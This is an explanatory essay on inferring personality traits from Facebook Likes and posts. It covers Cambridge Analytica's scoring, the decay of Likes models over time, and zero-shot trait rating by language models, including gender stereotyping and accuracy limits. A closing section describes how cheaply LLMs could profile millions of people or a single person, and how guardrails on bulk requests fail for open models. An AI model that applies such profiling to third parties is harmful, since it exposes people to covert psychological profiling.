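In the best-known commercial use of Likes, Aleksandr Kogan trained a model on people who had answered a questionnaire and applied it to tens of millions who hadn't. He did this for SCL, the parent group of Cambridge Analytica. The fullest official account is the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019). Cambridge Analytica never answered the complaint, so the commission could, under its own rules, find that the facts were as alleged, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material*.

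In the summer of 2014, a survey firm paid people in the US a few dollars each to answer questions and give an app access to their Facebook data. Kogan told MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) that the project did not recruit through a viral quiz, contrary to what many people believed. The app collected Likes from 250,000 to 270,000 participants and from 50 to 65 million of their friends. Kogan fitted a model to the participants' answers and Likes, then used it to score the friends. The project matched these scores to US voter records by name, date of birth and location, and SCL received scores for about 30 million people.

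The population changed at each step:

- The participants were people who take paid surveys and were willing to share their Facebook data. Half of them refused at first, and the project then added a false promise not to collect names or other identifiable information.
- Their friends had not signed up for surveys. Someone with 400 friends is also much more likely to know a participant than someone with 100, so the friends were probably more extraverted than average.
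- Only people whose details on Facebook agreed with a voter record could be matched. Any wrong match gave a voter a stranger's score. If 10% of matches were wrong, an r of 0.30 would fall to 0.27.

This was still a smaller change than applying a Facebook model to Twitter. The friends used the same site as the participants, in the same year, and could like the same pages. But they hadn't taken the questionnaire, so nobody could measure how much accuracy the model lost.

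### How accurate Kogan's scores were

In a March 2018 email to colleagues, published in The Outline's *Read the full Kogan email*, Kogan put the correlation between predicted and actual scores at about 0.3 for all five traits. That figure must come from people with questionnaire scores, so it doesn't directly describe the friends. A correlation of 0.3 places about 60% of people on the correct side of the median, though The Outline called the model basically no more accurate than flipping a coin.

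Kogan (2018) made the scores sound much worse in *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan*, reporting that they were right about all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong about all five for about 6%. He didn't define "right". If it means placing someone in the correct third of the population (low, medium or high), a model with an r of 0.30 is right about any one trait for 42% of people, compared with 33% by guessing. The results below also assume that the model's successes on the five traits are independent.

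| | All five right | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.4% | 13% |
| Model with r = 0.30 | 1.3% | 6.6% |
| Kogan's estimate | about 1% | about 6% |

Kogan's estimate is therefore about what an r of 0.30 would produce. By that estimate, the predictions were wrong about all five traits six times as often as they were right about all five, which is better than guessing, where the ratio is 32 to 1.

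Kogan also wrote that the scores were less accurate than assuming everyone is average. According to the email, most of the predictions were close to average, so Kogan's team spread them out to make them look more realistic. At an r of 0.3, giving predictions the same spread as the real scores raises the squared error from 0.91 to 1.4 times the variance, which is worse than assuming everyone is average. But spreading out the scores needn't have changed anyone's rank. A campaign that picked the 10% of people with the highest extraversion scores would still have reached an audience about half a standard deviation above average, if the model worked as well for the friends as for the participants.

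Kogan (2018), in *Testimony of Dr Aleksandr Kogan*, told US senators that there was "almost no chance this data could have been helpful to a political campaign". The accuracy figures alone don't support such a strong statement, and Kogan had an interest in playing down the scores, just as Cambridge Analytica had in promoting them. He also said at the hearing that the data had value for understanding trends in big groups but did not work for any one person (quoted in Courthouse News, *Cambridge Analytica Quiz Designer Apologizes For Data Mining Role*). That fits an r of 0.3 much better, though the correlation doesn't show whether tailored messages would have changed how such groups voted.

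The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020) examined the company's computers and internal messages. It concluded that SCL's models had some success with people in their training data but that accuracy for new people was "likely much lower". It found that some staff were sceptical too. The ICO was making a judgment about overfitting and did not measure how much accuracy fell between participants and their friends. It could not determine whether any particular part of a campaign had used Kogan's data.

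### Ten years of Likes from 601 Italians

Marengo and Settanni tested whether traits stay linked to the same kinds of interest over the years, as people's interests and Facebook itself change. They started with ten university students, who passed on a link to an app, and by June 2018 they had Likes and questionnaire answers from 2,349 people. They analysed the 601 who had been liking pages for at least ten years. About 74% of these were women, and 80% were 30 or younger.

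Facebook assigns each page a category, such as "Musician/band". Marengo and Settanni reduced 1,231 categories to 20 topics using a topic model, which groups categories that tend to appear together in people's lists of Likes. They counted each person's Likes by topic and year and correlated the counts with the person's trait scores in 2018.

Averaged over the ten years, the strongest correlations were only about 0.15 in size. Conscientiousness correlated −0.15 with Likes for musicians and related entertainment. Openness correlated 0.11 with an arts and culture topic, and extraversion correlated 0.12 with nightclubs and 0.10 with restaurants and food companies. No topic had an average correlation of 0.10 or more with agreeableness or emotional stability. Adjusting for age, gender and education made little difference.

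The result for conscientiousness may have little to do with music. More conscientious people liked fewer pages overall (a correlation of −0.15), and all 20 topics correlated negatively with the trait. Openness correlated 0.10 with the total number of Likes, almost as strongly as with any topic. Using each topic's share of a person's Likes, instead of the count, would show how much these correlations reflect particular interests. The links between extraversion and going out are more convincing, because Marengo and Settanni report no notable correlation between extraversion and the total number of Likes.

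### Why these correlations look so low

A correlation of 0.15 for one topic isn't comparable with the 2013 model's r of 0.40 for extraversion, because the model combines evidence from many pages. Suppose each of the 20 topics correlates 0.10 with a trait and 0.10 with every other topic. All 20 together would then correlate 0.26 with the trait, by the formula used earlier for accumulating Likes. If the topics instead correlate 0.50 with each other, perhaps because some people like more of everything, the combined correlation would be only 0.14. Grouping pages into topics also loses differences between pages in the same category, which a full model can use.

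The questionnaire has only two statements per trait, which lowers the correlations further. In the Italian version, internal consistency is expected to range from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.72 for extraversion. With those reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.15 would appear as 0.13 for extraversion but only 0.09 for agreeableness, just below the researchers' threshold. That could be why they found nothing notable for agreeableness.

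But the expected retest reliability is much higher, at 0.79 to 0.90, so a correlation of 0.15 would still appear as at least 0.13. The two measures differ because people can answer two statements the same way each time even if the statements cover quite different sides of a trait. Two statements still leave much of the trait unmeasured.

### How stable the links were

Marengo and Settanni report that most correlations were stable over the ten years, but their test could easily have missed a decline. They compared all 45 pairs of years for each trait and topic and applied a strict correction for the number of tests. With 601 people, a difference must then be about 0.19 to be statistically significant under the standard formula for comparing two separate samples. A correlation could fall from 0.15 to zero without reaching that threshold. A method that accounts for the same people appearing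 in every year would be more sensitive.

The confidence intervals are better evidence of stability. For conscientiousness and music, the interval is −0.18 to −0.14, which is very narrow for a sample of 601. Marengo and Settanni probably calculated it by resampling the ten yearly correlations rather than the people. If so, the correlation typically varied by only about 0.03 from year to year.

Openness was the main exception. For seven topics, it was more strongly related to recent Likes than to those from eight or nine years earlier. Marengo and Settanni suggest that open people keep looking for new interests, so their old Likes no longer describe them as well. The older counts are also noisier, because participants liked an average of 26 pages in the earliest year, or little more than one per topic, compared with 98 two years before the test. But noise should have weakened the correlations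 for conscientiousness and extraversion too, and those held up, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### How a fixed model ages

A fixed model can lose accuracy even if the links between traits and broad interests remain stable. Marengo and Settanni calculated new correlations for each year, using categories of page. If every musician popular in 2009 had been replaced by another by 2018, these correlations could have stayed the same, but a model with weights for the 2009 musicians would have become useless.

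A Likes model becomes less accurate over time partly because the pages it relies on lose popularity. "The Colbert Report", one of the 2013 model's best predictors of high intelligence, went off the air in 2014. Someone who would have liked it in 2012 may now like a newer show that has no weight in the model. With the invented values used earlier, r falls from 0.32 to 0.15 if the model has weights for only ten of a user's 68 pages.

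A page can also stay popular while its audience changes. A band that only adventurous listeners knew in 2010 may have a mainstream audience by 2026, but the old model still raises the openness score of everyone who likes it.

People have also changed how they use the Like button. In the Italian sample, the number of new Likes per year almost quadrupled between the earliest year and the peak. A regression adds up the weights of a person's Likes, so someone who starts liking four times as many pages can get a more extreme score without any change in personality. More recently, liking seems to have declined, which Social Media Today attributes partly to Facebook's feed no longer depending on Likes to predict what people want to see.

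Old data can be a problem even for a newly trained model. Novikov and colleagues put the correlation between people's trait scores several years apart at about 0.6, or higher if the period doesn't include the move from adolescence to adulthood. Suppose Likes predict people's scores at the time with an r of 0.40, and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.75. If those Likes are related to later scores only through the earlier trait, they would predict the later scores with an r of 0.40 × 0.6 / 0.75, or 0.32.

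No published test seems to have measured how much accuracy a Likes model loses over ten years. Most research on how models lose accuracy over time concerns language, because names in the news, the words people use to praise products and the words that mark political views all change. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization* (2024) notes that most earlier studies covered periods of more than ten years or formal text such as news and scientific papers. Luu and colleagues (2022) were an exception, examining declining performance over shorter periods and including social media. Given these studies, text-based personality models probably lose some accuracy over time too, but the studies don't show how quickly Likes models do.

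### What Likes data outsiders can still get

Retraining a model, or even checking an old one, requires new Likes and questionnaire scores from the same people. Such data was easy to collect in 2013, when Likes were public by default and apps could also read the Likes of a user's friends. In April 2014, Facebook announced that it would end apps' access to friends' data but gave existing apps another year. Kogan's app was one of these, which the FTC says made him an appealing partner for Cambridge Analytica.

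Apps can still read a complete list of the pages a person has liked if the person agrees and Meta, Facebook's parent company, approves the app, according to the permissions listed on Meta's website in April 2026. The allowed uses are personalising an app around someone's Likes and helping parents monitor children under 18. Academic research isn't among them. Apps can now see only those of a user's friends who use the same app. With separate approval, apps can also see how many people like a public page, but this total can't be linked to anyone's personality score.

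Meta has also withdrawn the Like button that other websites could display. Le and Lin (2025) announced in *Platform Evolution* that it would stop appearing on 10 February 2026 and said that its use had declined. The change doesn't affect Likes for pages on Facebook itself.

Access to other platform data is difficult too. Smart Data Research UK's *Written evidence to the House of Commons Science Innovation and Technology Committee* (2026) describes independent access in the UK as "limited in practice", despite recent laws that strengthened oversight. A researcher using an app to test how well the 2013 model works today would need several hundred users willing to share their Likes and fill in a questionnaire, and would need Meta's approval for a purpose that isn't on its list.

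## Reading traits with general-purpose language models

The hardest part of retraining or checking a Likes model is finding people who will share their Likes and fill in a questionnaire. Since 2023, researchers have tested a method that doesn't need these people for training. They give someone's posts to a general-purpose language model and ask it to rate the author's personality. Such models, which include GPT-4, have learned from vast amounts of text to respond to written instructions. The method is called zero-shot inference because the model gets no scored examples.

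### How the rating works

In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) used a very simple prompt, beginning "Rate the text on the Big Five personality dimensions", to get a rating from 1 to 5 for each trait. They split each person's latest 200 Facebook status updates into ten batches of 20 because the models of the time could take in only a limited amount of text at once. They ran each batch three times because a language model can give different answers to the same question. They then averaged the 30 ratings for each trait and correlated these averages with the questionnaire scores, as they would for a Likes model.

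Other researchers word the request differently. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani (2025) asked for scores between −0.5 and 0.5 and, in some versions, a confidence value for each score. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reduced the task to a choice between high and low.

A Likes model needs a weight for each page, learned from thousands of people with known personality scores. Zero-shot inference with a language model doesn't need these weights, and the same instruction works on tweets, emails or interview transcripts. But the language model relies entirely on what it learned from other text to interpret a post, and that includes stereotypes as well as sound knowledge about people.

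### The first results, on Facebook status updates

Peters and Matz sampled 1,000 adults from myPersonality who had all completed the 100-item questionnaire. Their average age was 24, and 63% were women. The average r was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did best on openness (0.33) and worst on conscientiousness (0.26), but the differences between traits were not statistically significant. Far fewer than 200 updates were enough to reach most of the accuracy.

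Park's model, trained on 66,732 people with personality scores, averaged 0.38 on posts from the same app. GPT-4's accuracy was only about a fifth lower.

For 68 of the users, Peters and Matz also had ratings from Facebook friends. GPT-4's scores correlated 0.28 with the friends' ratings, and the users' self-ratings correlated 0.30. If GPT-4's scores matched these users' self-ratings as closely as they did in the full sample, their partial correlation with friends' ratings, holding self-ratings constant, is about 0.20. The same partial correlation was 0.07 for Likes and about 0.13 for Park's model. GPT-4's is higher possibly because nobody had fitted it to self-ratings, so its scores may be more like an outsider's ratings. With only 68 people, though, the difference could easily be chance.

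### Stereotypes about gender and age

On the questionnaire, the women in the sample scored slightly higher than the men on agreeableness and clearly higher on neuroticism. GPT-4 rated the women higher on every trait except neuroticism, where its ratings of women and men did not differ significantly.

The test statistics in the paper imply that women scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than men on agreeableness in the questionnaire, but 0.89 higher in GPT-4's ratings. If an employer used GPT-4's ratings to pick the most agreeable tenth of a group with equal numbers of men and women, about 84% of those picked would be women, compared with about 57% using the questionnaire.

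The cause could be a stereotype in the model, or women may write more warmly on Facebook than equally agreeable men. GPT-4's ratings captured more than gender, though. When Peters and Matz standardised them separately for men and women, which removes the average difference, the correlations with self-reports barely changed. The rankings were also about as accurate for men as for women, although the absolute errors were larger for men on three traits.

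The abstract's claim that predictions were more accurate for younger people held only for GPT-3.5 on openness and conscientiousness. GPT-4's errors didn't differ by age on any trait. The comparison also split a group with an average age of 24 at its median age, so the "older" half was mostly people in their twenties and thirties. It provides little evidence of how well the method works for people of 60.

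### Newer models and other material

In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on posts that an app had collected in 2018 from 1,214 Italian Facebook users, mostly aged 18 to 25. The prompt described each trait with adjectives, and each model rated every year of a person's posts ten times.

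With both models and both years combined, r was 0.23 for extraversion, 0.20 for openness, 0.17 for conscientiousness, 0.14 for agreeableness and 0.13 for neuroticism. The abstract gives higher figures, up to 0.31, because it reports corrected correlations. These results control for age and sex, so the models detected something beyond those two variables.

The average of 0.17 is still little more than half of what GPT-4 achieved on myPersonality. Part of the gap arises because the Italian questionnaire had only ten statements, but after correcting both studies for unreliability, the Italian average is still lower, at about 0.25 against 0.32. The Italians had also written far less, averaging 35 posts in the last year and 59 in the year before. Because the studies differ in so many ways, the effect of language alone is unknown.

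The two models' ratings matched each other much more closely than either model's ratings matched the users' self-reports. For extraversion, the models' ratings correlated 0.83 with each other, while their combined ratings correlated 0.23 with self-reports. Models trained on similar text can make the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The similarity between their ratings also explains why combining them helped so little.

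Results from speech vary even more. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) used interviews in which 518 US adults talked about recent experiences. With GPT-4.1 Mini and two open models, no trait had an r above 0.25. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't improve the correlations. In a separate test of text length, the predictions had almost no accuracy with about 100 tokens (75 words), but were no better with a full transcript than with 1,000 tokens. In a follow-up, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) gave the same interviews to GPT-5 mini, and the average r was close to zero.

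Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They gave seven commercial models either recordings of people saying whatever was on their minds or daily video diaries. The models' ratings agreed with self-reports at least as closely as those of specially trained models and of people who knew the participants, and agreement was highest when the researchers averaged all seven models. The ratings also predicted daily behaviour and mental health.

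The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* reports that the study included just over 160 people. It opens by suggesting that AI may understand you better than your family and friends do, but later says the study didn't test this. The comparison with friends therefore relies on figures from other research, as did the 2015 comparison with spouses. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may reveal more when they talk freely than when they answer an interviewer's questions, which could explain why their own results were so much worse.

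### Lists of interests instead of text

No published study seems to have given a language model a list of Likes or followed accounts and compared its Big Five ratings with questionnaires. In principle, the method suits such lists because a language model can use the names of pages, even pages that nobody in a training sample had liked. From the invented table of Likes, for example, it could rate Cleo as outgoing because of names such as "Karaoke Nights" and "Beach Parties". The name "Curly Fries" would be less useful, because it doesn't suggest the link with intelligence in the 2013 model.

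In the closest test, Chen, Lu and colleagues (*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the Amazon browsing records of 46 people, with an average of about 275 actions per person. For each action, the model described what else the shopper could have chosen and inferred beliefs that might explain the choice. It then combined these beliefs into a written profile.

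The average r was −0.01 when the model rated traits directly from the profile and −0.10 when it answered a personality questionnaire as the shopper. Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to stereotyping, such as treating every careful shopper as an anxious introvert. To correct for this, they generated seven different profiles of each person, averaged the ratings, and moved them towards published population averages where the evidence was weak. This raised r to 0.10, which could still be due to chance in such a small sample.

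This is discouraging for Likes, but not decisive, because people often shop for practical reasons or for someone else.

Two other studies used traces of this kind to infer private attributes or demographics rather than personality. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports that models could reconstruct private attributes of 891 Australian Facebook users solely from the ads they were shown. For *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), researchers created 48 fake X accounts, some of which followed political or lifestyle accounts. X suspended 21 of the 48, so the findings on followed accounts are exploratory. Demographics were much easier than personality to predict from Likes, so a language model's success at inferring demographics wouldn't show that it can infer personality traits from the same traces.

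### Trained models on the same data

Zhu and colleagues (2026) also trained models on 80% of the interviews and tested them on the rest, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows the first of two training runs with GPT-4.1 mini.

| Material and model | People tested | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| myPersonality posts, GPT-4, zero-shot | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
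| Italian Facebook posts, GPT-4o, zero-shot | 1,214 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Interviews, GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | 518 | −0.03 | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Interviews, GPT-4.1 mini, trained | about 104 | −0.09 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Training made a very large difference for conscientiousness and agreeableness, perhaps too large to be believed. The interviews came from five groups, including firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and first-year students, and the questions differed between groups. A trained model can easily distinguish a firefighter's interview from a student's. If firefighters rated themselves as more conscientious, the model could predict part of the score just by recognising the group.

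Another result fits this explanation. A simpler model trained on 82 people predicted conscientiousness better (0.58) than the same model trained on 414 (0.48). A model should need far fewer people to learn to tell five groups apart than to learn the subtle signs of a trait. Testing accuracy within each group would show whether this explanation is right.

The questionnaire scores are also unusual. On a five-point scale, the interviewees averaged 2.6 for agreeableness and 2.7 for conscientiousness, compared with 3.6 and 3.4 in the published norms that Chen and colleagues used. The near-zero results for zero-shot inference may therefore be partly due to this sample.

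*Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (Maharjan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a trained model did 45% better than GPT-4o at predicting personality from Reddit posts. But the study treated 935,102 posts by at most 1,568 users as separate samples. If it also split the training and test sets by post, nearly every user in the test set had hundreds of posts in the training set, and the trained model could succeed by recognising someone's style or hobbies. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because its prompt described the posts as answers to five questions.

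*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* finds the same ranking in a large sample of written answers to personality questions. Zero-shot models agreed least with self-reports, and agreement rose as researchers customised the models more. Training therefore probably helps, but the modest gap between GPT-4 and Park's model may still be the best estimate of how much.

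### Whether the scores are at the right level

A zero-shot instruction usually doesn't include the distribution of people's scores. For example, the one in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) defines 81 to 120 points as high, regardless of how many people score in that range.

Language models often rate traits too high or too low. On Facebook posts, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini all underestimated agreeableness and conscientiousness. In the 2025 interview study, the models overestimated both, so a correction based on one kind of text could make scores less accurate on another. The errors also change between versions of a model. In the myPersonality sample, GPT-3.5 underestimated extraversion and GPT-4 overestimated it. A company that upgraded from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would see its users' extraversion scores rise even if the users hadn't changed.

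Marengo and colleagues report that their models' squared errors were well below those of random guesses between 1 and 7, but this is an easy standard to beat. Always guessing 4, the middle of the scale, does better than guessing at random, because it removes the variance of the guesses themselves:

$$\text{error of guessing 4} = \text{error of random guessing} - \text{variance of the guesses}$$

The variance of the random guesses is 4 if they were whole numbers and 3 if they could fall anywhere on the scale. For conscientiousness, random guessing had an error of 6.26, so always guessing 4 would have an error of 2.3 to 3.3. The language models' error was higher, at 5.22, and they also did worse than a constant 4 for extraversion and neuroticism. The ratings still ranked people better than chance, so they could help someone choose an audience, but they shouldn't be read as anyone's actual score.

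### Whether the models had seen the test data

A language model might have been trained on the same posts researchers use to test it. This could inflate the results if the posts were published with the users' questionnaire scores, but training on the posts alone would reveal little about those scores.

The risk that test data were also in a model's training data is greatest for old public collections. Piastra and Catellani tested GPT-4 on posts by nearly 300 X users and on more than 2,400 student essays, a collection that 360info calls a classic of computational linguistics. GPT-4's training data may well have included the essays and their scores. The risk is smaller for myPersonality, because only the extract with 250 users circulated widely, but Peters and Matz report no test for overlap. Marengo and colleagues collected their data privately, which makes overlap unlikely.

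Accuracy was lower on the private Italian data than on myPersonality. Overlap between myPersonality and the models' training data could explain this, but so could the Italian data's shorter questionnaire and smaller number of posts. A clearer test would use posts and scores collected after a model's training ended.

### How much of the transfer problem remains

Zero-shot inference solves the problem of mismatched inputs. Researchers don't have to match Facebook pages to Twitter accounts, and a word such as "jazz" no longer has a fixed weight, because the model can use the rest of the sentence to tell whether it means the music or the basketball team. A newer model will also have learned about newer bands and television shows.

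However, people present themselves differently on different platforms. *VIKI* (2025) describes a profiling tool that its developers applied to the public text of about 1,200 technology workers on GitHub, LinkedIn and X. The same person's apparent personality often changed from one site to another. Some of these differences may be errors, since the tool was typically off by 1.1 points on a five-point scale. But someone who is formal on LinkedIn and sarcastic on X will probably get different ratings from any method that relies on text.

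Accuracy on a new platform is also as hard to predict as before. The average r was about zero for GPT-5 mini on interviews and 0.31 for GPT-4 on myPersonality posts, while Wright and colleagues report agreement at least as good as specially trained models achieve. The ratings alone don't show how accurate they are, and repeating the question doesn't help because the models give nearly the same answer each time, even when it is wrong. None of these studies used the strongest models available by late 2026, which may do better. A company would still need questionnaire scores from a few hundred users to measure accuracy on its own platform.

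### What changes for misuse

Kogan's project paid more than 250,000 people to answer questions before it could score anyone else. A language model can rate people without this step. Chen and colleagues spent about $79 per shopper on their elaborate method, or roughly $5 per million tokens. At that rate, a single rating of 200 status updates costs about two and a half cents, and rating a million people about $25,000.

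The method also works on a single person. A landlord, a suspicious partner or a fraudster could not have trained a Likes model, but any of them can paste someone's posts into a chatbot. Some models can fetch the posts themselves. In the study with fake X accounts, all three web-enabled models used posts, replies, biographies and profile pictures from public accounts.

Peters and Matz suggest building guardrails into language models to stop people from obtaining profiles of thousands or millions of users. A provider could watch for bulk requests, but a single request to describe an author's personality looks much like an ordinary question about a text. Providers also can't enforce such guardrails on open models that people run on their own computers.

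The profiles are much cheaper to produce, but no more accurate. At GPT-4's average r of 0.31, an advertiser gets roughly the same audience as with an older model. The landlord gets a confidently worded description of one person that may well be wrong and is hard to check.
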